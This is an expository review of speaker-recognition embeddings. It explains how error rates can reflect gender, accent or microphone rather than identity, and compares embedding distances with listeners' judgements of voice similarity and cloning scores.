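A low equal error rate shows that the recordings contain something that differs between speakers and stays fairly constant within each one. That could be the individual voice, an attribute shared with many other people (such as gender or accent), or a property of the recording (such as the microphone). The error rate alone doesn't distinguish these cases, and even a system that encodes only gender can score well above chance.

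### A system that encodes only gender

Suppose a model gives the vector (1, 0) to every man and (0, 1) to every woman, like the earlier model that encoded only whether a voice was high or low. It can reject every mixed-gender pair, because these have a cosine of 0, but it can't distinguish a same-speaker pair from a pair of different speakers of the same gender, because both have a cosine of 1.

To find the equal error rate, let the system accept a random share $q$ of the pairs that score 1. It then wrongly rejects a share $1-q$ of the same-speaker pairs. If half of the different-speaker pairs are of mixed gender, it wrongly accepts a share $q$ of the other half, which is $q/2$ of the total. The two error rates are equal when

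$$1 - q = \frac{q}{2}, \quad \text{so} \quad q = \frac{2}{3} \quad \text{and} \quad \text{EER} = \frac{1}{3}$$

If the two speakers in every different-speaker pair have the same gender, the share of wrong acceptances is $q$ instead of $q/2$. The rates of wrong acceptances and wrong rejections are then equal at $q = 1/2$, which gives an equal error rate of 50%, the same as chance. The two tests use the same model and differ only in the choice of pairs.

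More generally, let $p$ be the share of different-speaker pairs that match on everything the system encodes. Setting $1-q = pq$ gives

$$\text{EER} = \frac{p}{1+p}$$

Each extra attribute makes $p$ smaller. With two genders and eight accents, all equally common and independent of each other, $p$ is 1/16 and the equal error rate is 1/17, or about 6%. A system with that error rate appears to recognize speakers, but it can't distinguish two women with the same accent.

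### Attributes in real embeddings

Speaker embeddings encode gender. *Causally Disentangled Contrastive Learning for Multilingual Speaker Embeddings* (2026) summarises earlier experiments in which a linear probe predicted gender with over 99.8% accuracy. Predictions of age were off by about 4.9 years on average, and accent was harder to predict than gender but easier than age. The probe's accuracy doesn't establish the paper's conclusion that one dominant direction carries gender, because a linear probe for two classes always uses a single direction, even when very little of the total variance lies along it.

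In *On Feature Importance and Interpretability of Speaker Representations*, Rautenberg, Kuhlmann and colleagues (2023) tested a wider range of voice properties on 300 German speakers. For the acoustic measurements, they trained predictors on 70% of the speakers and tested them on the rest. They scored the predictions by $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average. They predicted average pitch from the embeddings of a speaker recognition network with an $R^2$ of 0.93 to 0.95. Predictions of the average length of voiced stretches, which they considered to depend more on the words than on the speaker, scored only 0.43 to 0.51.

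The classifiers scored between 56% and 62% on hoarseness and nasality, hardly better than chance, compared with 99% or 100% on gender. However, a phonetician had labelled only 81 of the speakers as hoarse and 59 as nasal, so the classifiers had few examples to learn from. The embeddings may contain more information about these qualities than the test could detect.

In *Interpreting the Dimensions of Speaker Embedding Space*, Huckvale started from the main dimensions of the embedding space and asked how much of them ordinary descriptions of a voice can explain, whereas probing starts from an attribute and looks for it in the embedding. He computed an ECAPA-TDNN embedding for each of 10,000 speakers, balanced by gender. Principal component analysis described the space poorly, because its leading components captured little of the variance and worked differently for men and women. He therefore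 used UMAP, which can produce any number of coordinates. The quality of the result stopped improving after six coordinates.

Huckvale then tried to predict each of the six coordinates from age, gender and nine acoustic measurements. He used a linear model, then a small neural network, and finally added accent labels to the network's inputs. The table shows the correlation between the predicted and actual values.

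| UMAP dimension | Best linear predictors | Linear | Non-linear | Non-linear with accent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pitch, loudness, gender | 0.499 | 0.579 | 0.660 |
| 2 | Breathiness, intelligibility, brightness | 0.331 | 0.557 | 0.558 |
| 3 | Vocal tract length, age, pitch range | 0.209 | 0.275 | 0.616 |
| 4 | Pitch, irregularity, vocal tract length | 0.906 | 0.939 | 0.941 |
| 5 | Breathiness, loudness, brightness | 0.314 | 0.466 | 0.555 |
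| 6 | Vocal tract length, pitch, gender | 0.944 | 0.982 | 0.982 |

Dimensions 4 and 6 are almost entirely predictable from pitch, vocal tract length and related measurements. Dimension 3 appears to depend heavily on accent. The other three are largely unexplained, and their best predictors include loudness and intelligibility, which may reflect the microphone and its distance from the speaker as much as the voice. The individual correlations need some caution because UMAP's objective depends only on distances between points, so a rotated version of the six axes would fit equally well but give different correlations.

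*Interpreting Speaker Characteristics in the Dimensions of Self-Supervised Speech Features* (Janse van Rensburg, van Niekerk and Kamper, 2026) reports a similar mixture in models trained without speaker labels. The direction of greatest variance encoded pitch and gender, and other directions encoded intensity and noise level.

### Clusters within clusters

Hierarchical clustering can show how these attributes are arranged relative to individual speakers. Single-linkage clustering starts with every recording in its own cluster. It merges the two closest clusters, then the next two, and so on until only one is left. The distance between two clusters $h_p$ and $h_q$ is the distance between their closest members:

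$$\text{dist}(h_p, h_q) = \min_{i \in h_p,\; j \in h_q} \text{dist}(a_i, a_j)$$

Suppose three speakers have two recordings each on a line, the first speaker's at 0 and 1, the second's at 3 and 4.5, and the third's at 10 and 12.5. The algorithm joins the first speaker's recordings at a distance of 1 and the second's at 1.5. It then merges these two speakers at 2, the distance between their closest recordings. The third speaker's recordings join at 2.5, and all six recordings merge at 5.5. The resulting tree contains a cluster for each speaker, even though no single cut-off distance produces all three at once.

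Cluster-class matching compares such a tree with known labels. For a class $c$, such as all recordings of women, and a cluster $h$, precision is the share of the cluster that belongs to the class, and recall is the share of the class that falls in the cluster. The F-score combines the two:

$$F(c,h) = \frac{2\,|c \cap h|}{|c| + |h|}$$

The method finds the best-scoring cluster for each class, anywhere in the tree, and averages these scores, giving larger classes more weight. *Interpreting Hierarchical Organisation of Speaker Embeddings* (Xu, Wang and Plumbley, 2026) applied it to four-second clips of the 40 speakers in the VoxCeleb1 test set. Training had used only speaker labels. The score was 0.975 for speaker identity, 0.9997 for gender, 0.771 for nationality and 0.832 for combinations of nationality and gender.

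These scores have a minimum above zero, because the cluster at the top of the tree contains every recording and so has a recall of 1 for any class. A gender that accounts for half of the recordings scores at least 0.67 whatever the embeddings contain, and a nationality that accounts for 60% scores at least 0.75. The gender score is far above its minimum, but the nationality score of 0.771 is hard to interpret without knowing the score for shuffled labels.

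The researchers interpret individual clusters using the L-score, the lower of precision and recall. The best clusters for women and for men both scored above 0.999. The best cluster for Norwegian women scored 0.38, because most of its recordings were of other people, especially British women.

In an earlier analysis, *Explainable AI in Speaker Recognition*, Xu and colleagues found that the first split in the cluster tree divided men from women, and that combinations of nationality and gender appeared mostly further down. Single linkage measures the distance between the closest members of two clusters, so the gap between the sexes was wider than any step needed to connect the men to one another or the women to one another, apart from a few stray recordings. Mixed-gender pairs are therefore likely to be among the easiest for this network to reject.

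The nationality results are less secure. The later analysis divides 40 speakers into 13 combinations of nationality and gender, or about three speakers each, and some combinations may contain only one person. If there were only one Irish man, a perfect cluster of Irish men would show only that the network distinguishes him from other speakers. The earlier analysis reports a perfect L-score of 1.00 for Irish men, but the later one reports 0.09. The two used different sets of nationality labels, 12 in the earlier and 9 in the later. The earlier paper suggests that Irish, British and Canadian men form a larger cluster because of historical and linguistic ties. With so few speakers, chance similarities between individuals could produce the same pattern.

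### Breaking an embedding into interpretable features

The attributes so far come from lists that researchers drew up in advance. A sparse autoencoder looks for features without such a list. It turns an embedding $x$ into a much longer vector $z$ and then reconstructs the embedding from it:

$$z = \text{ReLU}(Ax + b), \qquad x \approx Wz$$

Here ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and training limits how many coordinates of $z$ can be active at once, in the hope that each coordinate stands for one recognisable property. Sparse autoencoders trained on embeddings from TitaNet, a speaker recognition network, have produced features for language and for music, which is a property of the recording rather than the speaker.

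*LISE* (Wu, Gan and colleagues, 2026) argues that this method suits text better than voices, because a text model deals with thousands of distinct concepts, whereas earlier studies used only 24 or 44 descriptors for voices, and a voice can lie anywhere between "dark" and "bright". The paper instead approximates each speaker's embedding as a weighted sum of 35 nearly orthogonal components, with no negative weights. Speaker verification with these approximations remained fairly accurate. For ECAPA-TDNN, the equal error rate rose from 1.80% to 2.10%.

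They also tested whether people could hear what each component represented. Twenty-five listeners heard the three speakers with the highest weights on a component and the three with the lowest, then assigned other speakers with extreme weights to one group or the other. The listeners were right 83.9% of the time, compared with 59.1% for principal components and 50% for guessing. They described some of the clearest components as "slower-paced female" and "male, creaky voice". If one group was mostly women and the other mostly men, listeners could have answered correctly from gender alone, so the test doesn't show that all 35 components capture different qualities.

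Three of the 35 components captured the language spoken, even though Wu and colleagues regard VoxCeleb as mainly English. Language is thus a factor with both methods.

*Functionnally-grounded evaluation of dimensional interpretability in sparse speaker representations* (Saget, Dugué and colleagues, 2026) gives some reason to doubt that sparsity is a poor fit for voices. The researchers trained three kinds of sparse autoencoder and found that sparsity and orthogonality, which keeps components at right angles, were about equally effective on several computed measures of interpretability. Wu and colleagues' main evidence comes from listeners instead, so the two results may not conflict.

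### When the recordings differ along with the speakers

A feature for music would help a system tell two YouTube celebrities apart if one of them always appeared with a soundtrack. The same problem arises whenever a property of the recordings correlates with the speaker. In the shared home, each person might talk to the assistant through their own phone, so the clusters the inspector finds could reflect differences between the phones rather than the voices.

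*What Does the Speaker Embedding Encode?* provides evidence that embeddings carry information about the recording device. Wang and colleagues trained classifiers on three older types of embedding to identify which of six handsets had made a recording. All three classifiers scored well above the chance rate of 16.7%.

Handset differences can make the equal error rate misleading. Suppose a system encodes only the handset, each speaker always uses one handset, and a sixth of different-speaker pairs share one. By the earlier formula, the equal error rate is 1/7, or about 14%, even though the system encodes nothing about voices. If speakers swap handsets so that same-speaker pairs are no more likely than different-speaker pairs to share one, the rate rises to 50%.

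Clips from the same video share most of the conditions of a recording session, such as the room, the background noise, the distance to the microphone and the speaker's health that day. Audiobook volunteers usually record at home with their own equipment, so recordings by one volunteer also tend to share some of these conditions.

Differences in what speakers say can also move their embeddings apart. Using recordings of 30 fixed sentences, Wang and colleagues found that a classifier could identify the sentence from an averaged embedding nearly 95% of the time. The average still depends on which sounds occur and how often. If each speaker in a dataset reads a different text, the texts may therefore account for some of the separation between speakers. Emotion may also contribute if one speaker's clips are mostly angry and another's mostly calm.

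Speaking rate was also easy to predict, with accuracies of 77% to 95% for the three types of embedding. The researchers had created two of the three classes by slowing down or speeding up the recordings, so the classifier may have detected traces of that processing.

### Experiments on language

The effect of language is usually hard to study because recordings in different languages tend to come from different sources. *On the influence of language similarity in non-target speaker verification trials* (Reuter and Jessen, 2025) reduces this problem by using GlobalPhone, a collection of read sentences recorded under uniform conditions across languages. Reuter and Jessen cut each recording to five seconds of speech and compared ECAPA-TDNN embeddings of different speakers of the same sex.

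Among women, the average cosine between different speakers of the same language was about 0.28 across the 14 languages tested. For 13 of the languages, two speakers of that language were more similar on average than one of its speakers and a speaker of any other language. The exception was Bulgarian, whose speakers were as similar to Russian speakers as to one another. The size of the effect varied a great deal:

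| Languages of the two women | Average cosine |
|---|---|
| Thai and Thai | 0.398 |
| Russian and Russian | 0.293 |
| Russian and Czech | 0.234 |
| English and English | 0.121 |
| Thai and Russian | 0.106 |
| English and Russian | 0.077 |

A threshold of 0.3 might reject most pairs of English women and accept most pairs of Thai women. Reuter and Jessen link the difference to the training data, which is mainly English. Speakers of languages that were rare or absent in training also scored higher when their languages were related, as with Russian and Czech. GlobalPhone contains no English, so the English recordings came from LibriSpeech. The low scores between English and the other languages may therefore partly reflect a difference between the two collections, although Reuter and Jessen describe their acoustic conditions as very similar.

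Each person in this comparison spoke only one language, so the results can't show how far a single speaker's embedding moves when the language changes. Recordings of bilingual speakers can show this. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like cross-language generalisation in deep neural speaker embeddings and its acoustic foundations*, used recordings of ten women who spoke Cantonese and English, with two short greetings in each language. They compared the recordings using 18 speaker recognition models, both before and after further training on Cantonese.

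All the speakers were women from the same collection, so differences in gender couldn't help separate them. Every pair combined two different greetings, even when the speaker was the same, so shared text couldn't raise the same-speaker scores.

On average, same-speaker pairs had a cosine similarity of 0.78 and different-speaker pairs 0.60. The gap was 0.21 within English and 0.19 within Cantonese, but fell to 0.16 when one recording was in English and the other in Cantonese. The difference in language therefore removed between a sixth and a quarter of the gap. The further training, on about nine hours of Cantonese, made no detectable difference to the gap.

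This is good evidence that these models encode something that stays with a speaker across languages, but there were only ten speakers and the recordings lasted less than two seconds. The gap also doesn't measure how much the scores overlap. The experiment didn't compare recording sessions, so room noise or microphone position could still have contributed to the same-speaker scores.

### Controls for a separation test

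The simplest precaution is to match the different-speaker pairs by text, language and microphone type as well as by gender, age and accent. In the formula, matching raises $p$ towards 1 for the matched attributes, so a system that encodes only those attributes drops to chance.

The two recordings in a same-speaker pair, by contrast, should contain different words and come from different days, and preferably from different rooms and devices. In the strictest design, all same-speaker pairs differ in handset and text, while all different-speaker pairs share both. A system that encodes only the handset would then get every pair wrong, for an equal error rate of 100%. An error rate below 50% would have to come from something other than the handset.

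Varying one property within a single speaker also helps. Carbonneau and colleagues divided one person's recordings into two groups by length and found that embedding systems could partly tell the groups apart. The inspector could do the same with microphone, session or language. If the equal error rate between the groups is well below 50%, that property moves the embeddings even when the speaker doesn't change.

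Simple acoustic features can distinguish speakers without a neural network. Kuhlmann, Meise and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Speaker Embedding Disentanglement on Natural Read Speech*, summarised each recording with 62 statistics, such as average pitch and the frequencies that the vocal tract amplifies. A linear classifier using only these statistics picked the correct speaker from 1,100 audiobook readers 82.9% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for guessing. For the related task of comparing voice timbre, Chiu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Voice Timbre Attribute Detection with Compact and Interpretable Training-Free Acoustic Parameters*, found that 26 simple acoustic parameters performed about as well as neural speaker embeddings.

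High speaker accuracy from a large speech model may therefore reflect little more than pitch and the shape of the spectrum. Acoustic features can also reflect recording conditions. Kuhlmann and colleagues trained and tested their classifier on recordings of the same readers, so some of its accuracy may come from each reader's microphone and room. A second baseline that uses only the silences between words can estimate how much. If the background noise alone identifies the speaker, the dataset isn't suitable for measuring how well a model separates voices.

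Matched pairs don't suit every purpose. An assistant in a home with one man and one woman only has to tell a man's voice from a woman's, so an error rate from same-gender pairs would be too high. Reporting same-gender and mixed-gender pairs separately lets readers use the number that fits their case.

### Is pitch a confound or part of identity?

Controlling for pitch in the same way as microphones may seem odd, because pitch depends partly on the size of a person's vocal folds and so stays with the speaker across recordings. Average pitch came first in Kuhlmann and colleagues' ranking of acoustic features by how well they distinguished speakers. On this view, a voice consists of attributes like pitch. Each is common, but the combination can be rare enough to identify a person, just as far fewer people share a height, an eye colour and a birthday than share any one of them. Removing every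 named attribute could leave nothing that a listener would recognise as a voice.

The counterargument is that recognising an attribute is different from recognising a person. Many people share the same average pitch, and one person's pitch changes with mood, illness and time of day. Known attributes also leave out much of what distinguishes speakers. Wu and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which replacing x-vectors with the outputs of attribute classifiers raised the equal error rate from 2.3% to 17.0%. By the formula above, a system that only sorted people into five equally common groups would have an equal error rate of about 17%. Wu and colleagues suggest that finer qualities, such as breathiness and roughness, account for some of the difference between x-vectors and the classifier outputs.

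The way a person's voice varies may also be part of its identity. Lee and Kreiman recorded 50 women and 50 men over three days to study how voice quality changes within each speaker. They hypothesised that speakers would share a few dimensions of variation, but that much of what characterises a person's voice would be particular to that person. If so, no fixed list of attributes can fully describe every voice, and two speakers matched on such a list would still differ in ways a model could detect.

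Separation based on pitch is valid evidence that a model can tell apart the voices in a particular group of people. It doesn't show that the model recognises individuals, because pitch alone could explain the result, and only comparing speakers with similar pitch can rule that out. Separation based on microphone differences is not valid evidence for either claim. An audio language model might rely on pitch, and an assistant that did so could keep a mother's medical test from her husband but reveal it to her sister, whose voice has a similar pitch.

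## Do distances between embeddings match how alike two voices sound?

A caller might mistake one sister for another on the phone. A speaker verification network is trained to tell them apart, which pushes their embeddings apart however alike they sound. The network can therefore be very good at verification while the distances between its embeddings are a poor guide to how similar two voices sound to a listener. Researchers still use these distances to measure how similar voices sound, especially in voice cloning, where a speech synthesiser imitates a person from a short recording.

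### How the training loss arranges speakers

The loss is the quantity that training reduces. Most speaker recognition networks use one of two families of loss, which lead to different arrangements of speaker embeddings.

**Classification losses** compare each recording with a fixed list of training speakers. The network stores one vector per training speaker, the class centre, and training adjusts these centres along with the rest of the network. Centres and embeddings all have length one, so only the angle $\theta_j$ between an embedding and the centre of speaker $j$ matters. AAM-Softmax, the loss behind ECAPA-TDNN, adds a margin $m$ to the angle for the correct speaker $y$:

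$$L = -\log\frac{e^{s\cos(\theta_y+m)}}{e^{s\cos(\theta_y+m)}+\sum_{j\neq y}e^{s\cos\theta_j}}$$

The constant $s$ controls how sharply the loss responds to small differences in cosine.

Suppose two speakers' centres are 60° apart and an embedding lies on the arc between them. Without a margin, the two speakers' scores tie when the embedding is 30° from each centre. Adding a margin of 12° (close to the usual 0.2 radians) to the angle from the correct centre moves the tie to 24° from that centre, because 24° plus 12° equals the 36° to the other centre. Training therefore has to pack each speaker's embeddings into a narrower cone. AM-Softmax instead subtracts the margin from the cosine, so the correct speaker's score becomes $\cos\theta_y - m$. With a margin of 0.2, the tie moves to about 18°, which is stricter. The normalised softmax loss (NSL) has no margin.

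All three losses push an embedding away from every other speaker's centre, most strongly from the nearest ones. With thousands of training speakers, spreading the centres over many directions keeps the loss low. None of the losses rewards keeping two similar voices close together.

**Prototypical losses** compare recordings with each other and have no permanent centres. Each training step draws a batch of $N$ speakers with a few recordings each, holds out one recording $x_j$ per speaker, and averages the speaker's other recordings into a reference $c_j$. The loss is

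$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j}\log\frac{e^{S(x_j,c_j)}}{\sum_k e^{S(x_j,c_k)}}$$

where $S$ is the negative squared distance in the original version and a rescaled cosine in the angular version. The held-out recording only has to be closer to its own speaker's reference than to the others in that batch. There is no margin, and a few hundred speakers compete at a time instead of several thousand. This plausibly puts less pressure on the network to use every available direction, although the argument is informal and needs measurement.

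### Verification accuracy and agreement with listeners

Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Automated Voice Similarity by Shifting from EER to Embedding Geometry*, measured which directions the embeddings used and how well distances between them matched listeners' judgments. They trained five kinds of model on VoxCeleb2 with each of seven losses, repeating each combination three times from different random starting points, for 105 training runs. Three of the models were ECAPA-TDNN, Fast ResNet-34 and ReDimNet-B2. The other two fed the outputs of WavLM's layers into an ECAPA-TDNN network, one with WavLM frozen and the other with WavLM trained further.

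The listener ratings came from *VoxSim* (2024), a dataset built from VoxCeleb1 recordings. Thirteen listeners rated how similar two speakers sounded on a scale from 1 to 6, with about two ratings per pair. They were told to focus on the voice and ignore the words, the language and the acoustic surroundings.

Chen and colleagues measured agreement with listeners using the Spearman rank correlation between cosine similarity and average rating. The correlation is 1 when both measures rank the pairs in the same order, −1 when the orders are opposite, and near 0 when they are unrelated. It covers only the 16,905 different-speaker pairs. Across all the rated pairs, a rule that gives 1 to every same-speaker pair and 0 to every other pair reaches 0.715, even though it can't show which different voices sound more alike. The table gives the results for ECAPA-TDNN, and its last column gives the range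 of agreement across all five kinds of model.

| Loss | EER | Agreement | Effective dimensionality | Agreement, all models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angular prototypical | 1.47% | 0.406 | 33.0 | 0.401–0.499 |
| Prototypical | 1.92% | 0.395 | 27.1 | 0.395–0.491 |
| SupCon | 5.59% | 0.295 | 34.3 | 0.295–0.356 |
| GE2E | 1.59% | 0.282 | 41.1 | 0.280–0.346 |
| NSL | 2.10% | 0.207 | 59.1 | 0.171–0.298 |
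| AAM-Softmax | 1.47% | 0.111 | 74.5 | 0.111–0.239 |
| AM-Softmax | 1.62% | 0.080 | 98.3 | 0.080–0.158 |

(GE2E and SupCon also compare recordings within a batch, but in different ways from the prototypical losses.)

AAM-Softmax and the angular prototypical loss both give an equal error rate of 1.47%, but agreement with listeners' judgments of how alike voices sound is nearly four times as high for the prototypical loss. Over all 35 combinations of model and loss, the correlation between the equal error rate and agreement was only +0.07. Within single models it ranged from −0.68 to +0.61, and none of these correlations differed significantly from zero. Four publicly available speaker recognition networks also had low error rates but poor agreement with listeners.

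The paper says the gain in agreement came without any drop in verification accuracy, which is nearly right. The angular prototypical loss had the lowest error rate, or tied for it, in three of the five kinds of model. In the other two, its error rate was 0.17 percentage points above the best.

The near-zero correlation applies to networks that are good at verification, since 32 of the 35 error rates were between 1% and 3%. It can't hold across the full range of error rates, because a network whose embeddings contain nothing about the voice would have an error rate of 50% and no agreement with listeners.

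### Effective dimensionality

To measure how evenly a network spreads its speakers over directions, Chen and colleagues computed a centroid for each of the 1,251 speakers in VoxSim and ran principal component analysis on the centroids. Each component has an eigenvalue $\lambda_i$, the variance of the centroids along that direction. The effective dimensionality is

$$d_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

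If the eigenvalues are 4, 1 and 1, their sum is 6 and the sum of their squares is 18, so $d_{\text{eff}}$ is 36/18 = 2. Eigenvalues of 2, 2 and 2 have the same sum, but the sum of their squares is 12, so $d_{\text{eff}}$ is 36/12 = 3. The speakers vary in three directions in both cases, but in the first, most of the variation is along one direction.

The fewer directions a network spread its speakers over, the better its similarities matched listeners' ratings. The correlation between effective dimensionality and agreement with listeners was −0.95 over the 35 combinations, and −0.93 or stronger within four of the five kinds of model. In the fifth, ReDimNet-B2, it was −0.71, which could have arisen by chance (p = 0.088). To explain the negative correlation, Chen and colleagues point to earlier perceptual research in which a few dimensions were enough to capture people's judgements of voice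 similarity.

The formula also has a meaning that suggests a simpler explanation. Take two speakers at random, with centred centroids $x$ and $y$. Then

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\left[(x\cdot y)^2\right]}{\left(\mathbb{E}\lVert x\rVert^2\right)^2} = \frac{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}{\left(\sum_i\lambda_i\right)^2} = \frac{1}{d_{\text{eff}}}$$

If the centroids have equal lengths, the left side is the average squared cosine between different speakers. Different speakers therefore typically have cosines within about 0.10 of zero when the effective dimensionality is 98, and within about 0.19 when it is 27. If a network has many effective dimensions, nearly all pairs of different speakers get similar scores, so small changes in background noise or word choice can change how the pairs rank by similarity, whether or not human voice perception has few dimensions.

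### What the bottleneck experiment adds

The seven losses differ in more than effective dimensionality. For example, the classification losses used batches of 200 recordings, and the others used batches of up to 800. To change the dimensionality more directly, Chen and colleagues retrained ECAPA-TDNN with embeddings of different widths, keeping the loss and the rest of the network the same. The table shows two of the four losses they tried.

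| Width | AM-Softmax: EER | Agreement | $d_{\text{eff}}$ | Prototypical: EER | Agreement | $d_{\text{eff}}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 1.56% | 0.079 | 101.6 | 2.02% | 0.387 | 27.3 |
| 192 | 1.62% | 0.080 | 98.3 | 1.92% | 0.395 | 27.1 |
| 32 | 2.74% | 0.252 | 23.9 | 2.61% | 0.464 | 13.9 |
| 10 | 6.63% | 0.501 | 5.4 | 6.40% | 0.564 | 5.6 |
| 3 | 20.48% | 0.738 | 1.5 | 13.06% | 0.654 | 1.9 |

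Widening the embedding from 192 to 512 numbers changed almost nothing, because the network left the extra directions largely unused. Narrowing it raised agreement at every step for these two losses. AM-Softmax went from the worst agreement in the main experiment to the best in the whole study, at the price of an equal error rate of about 20%. (With AAM-Softmax, two of the three runs at a width of three failed to learn, and average agreement fell to 0.287.)

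This is much better evidence than the correlation alone because only the width changed, so the narrower embedding must have caused the rise in agreement. But the choice of loss also affects agreement in some way that effective dimensionality doesn't explain. AM-Softmax at a width of 32 has a lower effective dimensionality than the prototypical loss at 192 (23.9 against 27.1), so it should agree better with listeners, but it agrees much less (0.252 against 0.395). In the main experiment, SupCon and the angular prototypical loss have nearly equal effective dimensionalities, 34.3 and 33.0, but agreements of 0.295 and 0.406. At a width of ten, though, the gap in agreement between the two losses in the table is small.

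A narrow embedding also has less room for information about the voice, and what remains may be crude. By the formula for a system that encodes only shared attributes, a system that only sorted people into four equally common groups would have an equal error rate of 20%. Gender could be one of the attributes that define those groups. If half of VoxSim's different-speaker pairs were of mixed gender and listeners rated all of these below all the others, a system that encoded only gender would reach an agreement of up to 0.87. Chen and colleagues removed the shortcut that same-speaker pairs provide, but they don't report agreement separately for same-gender pairs, which would remove the shortcut that gender provides.

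An experiment could also change the effective dimensionality of a finished embedding by stretching some directions and shrinking others, which is reversible and so loses no information. If that alone raised agreement on same-gender pairs, the case for geometry would be much stronger.

### The limits of one set of ratings

All the agreement values in the study come from the same 13 listeners and the same celebrity recordings, with only about two ratings per pair. If any two listeners' ratings correlated at 0.4, even a perfect measure of what listeners hear on average could correlate at most about 0.76 with the mean of two ratings. With 20 ratings per pair, the limit would be about 0.96. So an agreement of 0.738 could be close to the maximum or well below it, depending on how consistent the listeners were.

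*Automatic Evaluation of Speaker Similarity* (2022) shows how to estimate a limit on how closely an automatic score can match listeners' judgements. It uses 730,308 ratings of synthetic voices, with at least 20 listeners for each example. The ratings varied considerably, even though the listeners were trained professionals. The researchers randomly divided the listeners into two groups and compared the groups' average scores. An automatic score is unlikely to match listeners better than the two groups match each other.

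Listeners also make many errors. Chen and colleagues cite an error rate of 17.7% for people verifying speakers on VoxSim, close to the three-dimensional network's 20.5%. Similar error rates would support the comparison with human hearing only if the network and the listeners confused the same pairs.

How alike two voices sound also depends on the listener. *Evaluating Speaker Identity Coding in Self-supervised Models and Humans* (Elbanna, 2023) reviews evidence that recognising a familiar voice and telling unfamiliar voices apart are separate abilities, since a brain injury can damage one and spare the other. People who don't know a speaker also tend to mistake varied recordings of that speaker for several people. The father would probably notice differences between his wife's voice and her sister's that VoxSim's listeners would miss, and no single distance could match both his judgement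 and theirs.

### Other comparisons with listeners

Elbanna asked online listeners whether two recordings came from the same speaker and compared their performance with distances between the recordings' representations. The conclusion casts doubt on using these distances to measure how similar two speakers are. Classifiers trained on the same kinds of model gave a more favourable result, as their accuracy at identifying speakers resembled human voice perception when the speech changed in pitch, emotion, language or other ways.

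Carbonneau and colleagues, however, cite results from the Voice Conversion Challenge 2020, a competition between systems that turn one person's voice into another's, in which embedding distances correlated with human judgements. These results may not conflict with those of Chen and colleagues, because a converted voice can miss its target by a wide margin, which even a crude measure would detect. Ranking thousands of pairs of different real speakers requires finer distinctions.

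Kunešová, Hanzlíček and Matoušek (2025), in *An Exploration of ECAPA-TDNN and x-vector Speaker Representations*, found that embedding distances partly agreed with how alike voices sounded to listeners. They built three versions of a speech synthesiser, each using a different speaker embedding to represent the voice being imitated. One used the system's original embedding network, H/ASP, and the others used ECAPA-TDNN and x-vectors. Each version imitated 24 Czech speakers from radio broadcasts, and 23 listeners rated how much the imitations sounded like the speakers, from 0 to 100. The average ratings were 47.3 for H/ASP, 42.6 for ECAPA-TDNN and 41.0 for x-vectors.

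The researchers then used four embedding networks to compute the cosine distance from each imitation to real recordings of its target. The distances from ECAPA-TDNN and TitaNet ranked the versions in the same order as the listeners did. In one of the other networks, the ECAPA-TDNN version was closest, with a distance of 0.649 compared with 0.674 for the H/ASP version. Pooled over all four networks, the distances matched the listeners' order, and the differences between versions were statistically significant.

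That match is modest evidence. Three versions can be ranked in only six ways, so the rankings could match by chance, and the significance test treats four judgements of one speaker as if they were of four different speakers. Two of the embedding models also weren't independent of the versions they scored, because training had used ECAPA-TDNN to make one version's output resemble its targets and x-vectors to do the same for another.

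For the judge that scored the ECAPA-TDNN version best, the average distance between a target's real recording and another person's was 0.573. All three synthesised imitations were further from the target, at 0.649 to 0.681. By this measure, a random stranger sounds more like the target, on average, than any of the imitations do. Listeners, however, gave the imitations average ratings just below 50, which their instructions described as quite similar voices with an even chance of being the same person. The judge's distances probably reflect something that synthetic speech has in common, such as its sound quality.

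### Similarity scores for cloned voices

Researchers usually measure the success of voice cloning by the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the cloned speech and a real recording. *Voice Cloning* (2025), a survey, calls this measure objective but adds that the choice of embedding network makes it partly subjective. The result also depends on what researchers choose to compare.

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give an example from a common test in which the system hears the first three seconds of a recording and continues in the same voice. Researchers have scored this test in two ways. Comparing the three real seconds with only the synthetic continuation gave 0.754 in the example, while comparing the entire original recording with the entire output gave 0.905. Part of the higher score comes from comparing a real recording with itself, because the output still begins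 with the three real seconds.

The test also varies between papers. Some researchers use the last three seconds of a segment as the prompt instead of the first three. Others compare the output with the system's reconstruction of the prompt, so a poor reconstruction changes what the clone is measured against. Scores from two papers are therefore often not comparable, even when both use the same embedding network and recordings.

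Sound quality can change the score when the voice stays the same. Carbonneau and colleagues added white noise to recordings and tested whether seven embedding systems could separate the noisy copies from clean speech by the same person. An equal error rate of about 50% means a system can't tell the recordings apart. Noise 20 decibels quieter than the speech lowered the rates from that level to between 15% and 38%. A filter that changed the balance of high and low frequencies left most systems between 28% and 48%, but reduced one, GE2E, to 7% or less. People often record themselves on cheap microphones, and a cloning system may produce cleaner audio than it received, so a low score could reflect the cleaner sound.

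### Emotional and accented speech

Strong emotion also moves a speaker's embedding, which can look like a change of speaker in a similarity score. Song, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnose, Then Refine*, compared three systems that try to speak with a requested emotion. They scored each output first against a neutral recording of the target speaker, then against five other recordings of the same speaker expressing that emotion.

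| System | Emotion rating (1–5) | Similarity to neutral speech | Similarity to emotional speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| CosyVoice2 | 2.25 | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| EmoVoice | 4.13 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| Refiner (their own) | 4.04 | 0.68 | 0.77 |

CosyVoice2 ranks first on the usual score and last on the other. Listeners also rated it by far the lowest for emotion, so its high score probably came from staying close to neutral speech. The usual score is therefore higher for a system that doesn't follow part of its instructions.

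Song and colleagues read the last column as a sign that the other two systems preserved the speaker's identity. But one person's angry speech may also resemble another's, so a system could gain similarity from the emotion alone. Comparing the output with speech from other people expressing the same emotion would show how much of the gain is specific to the target speaker.

Accents pose the opposite problem, because listeners may notice a loss that the distances don't reflect. In *Acoustic and Perceptual Differences Between Standard and Accented Speech*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026) used three commercial systems to clone 20 speakers of standard Mandarin and 20 with heavy regional accents. The distance between original and clone was larger for accented speakers in all five embedding networks they tested, and clearly so in three. With ECAPA-TDNN, it was 0.491 for accented speakers and 0.416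 for standard speakers.

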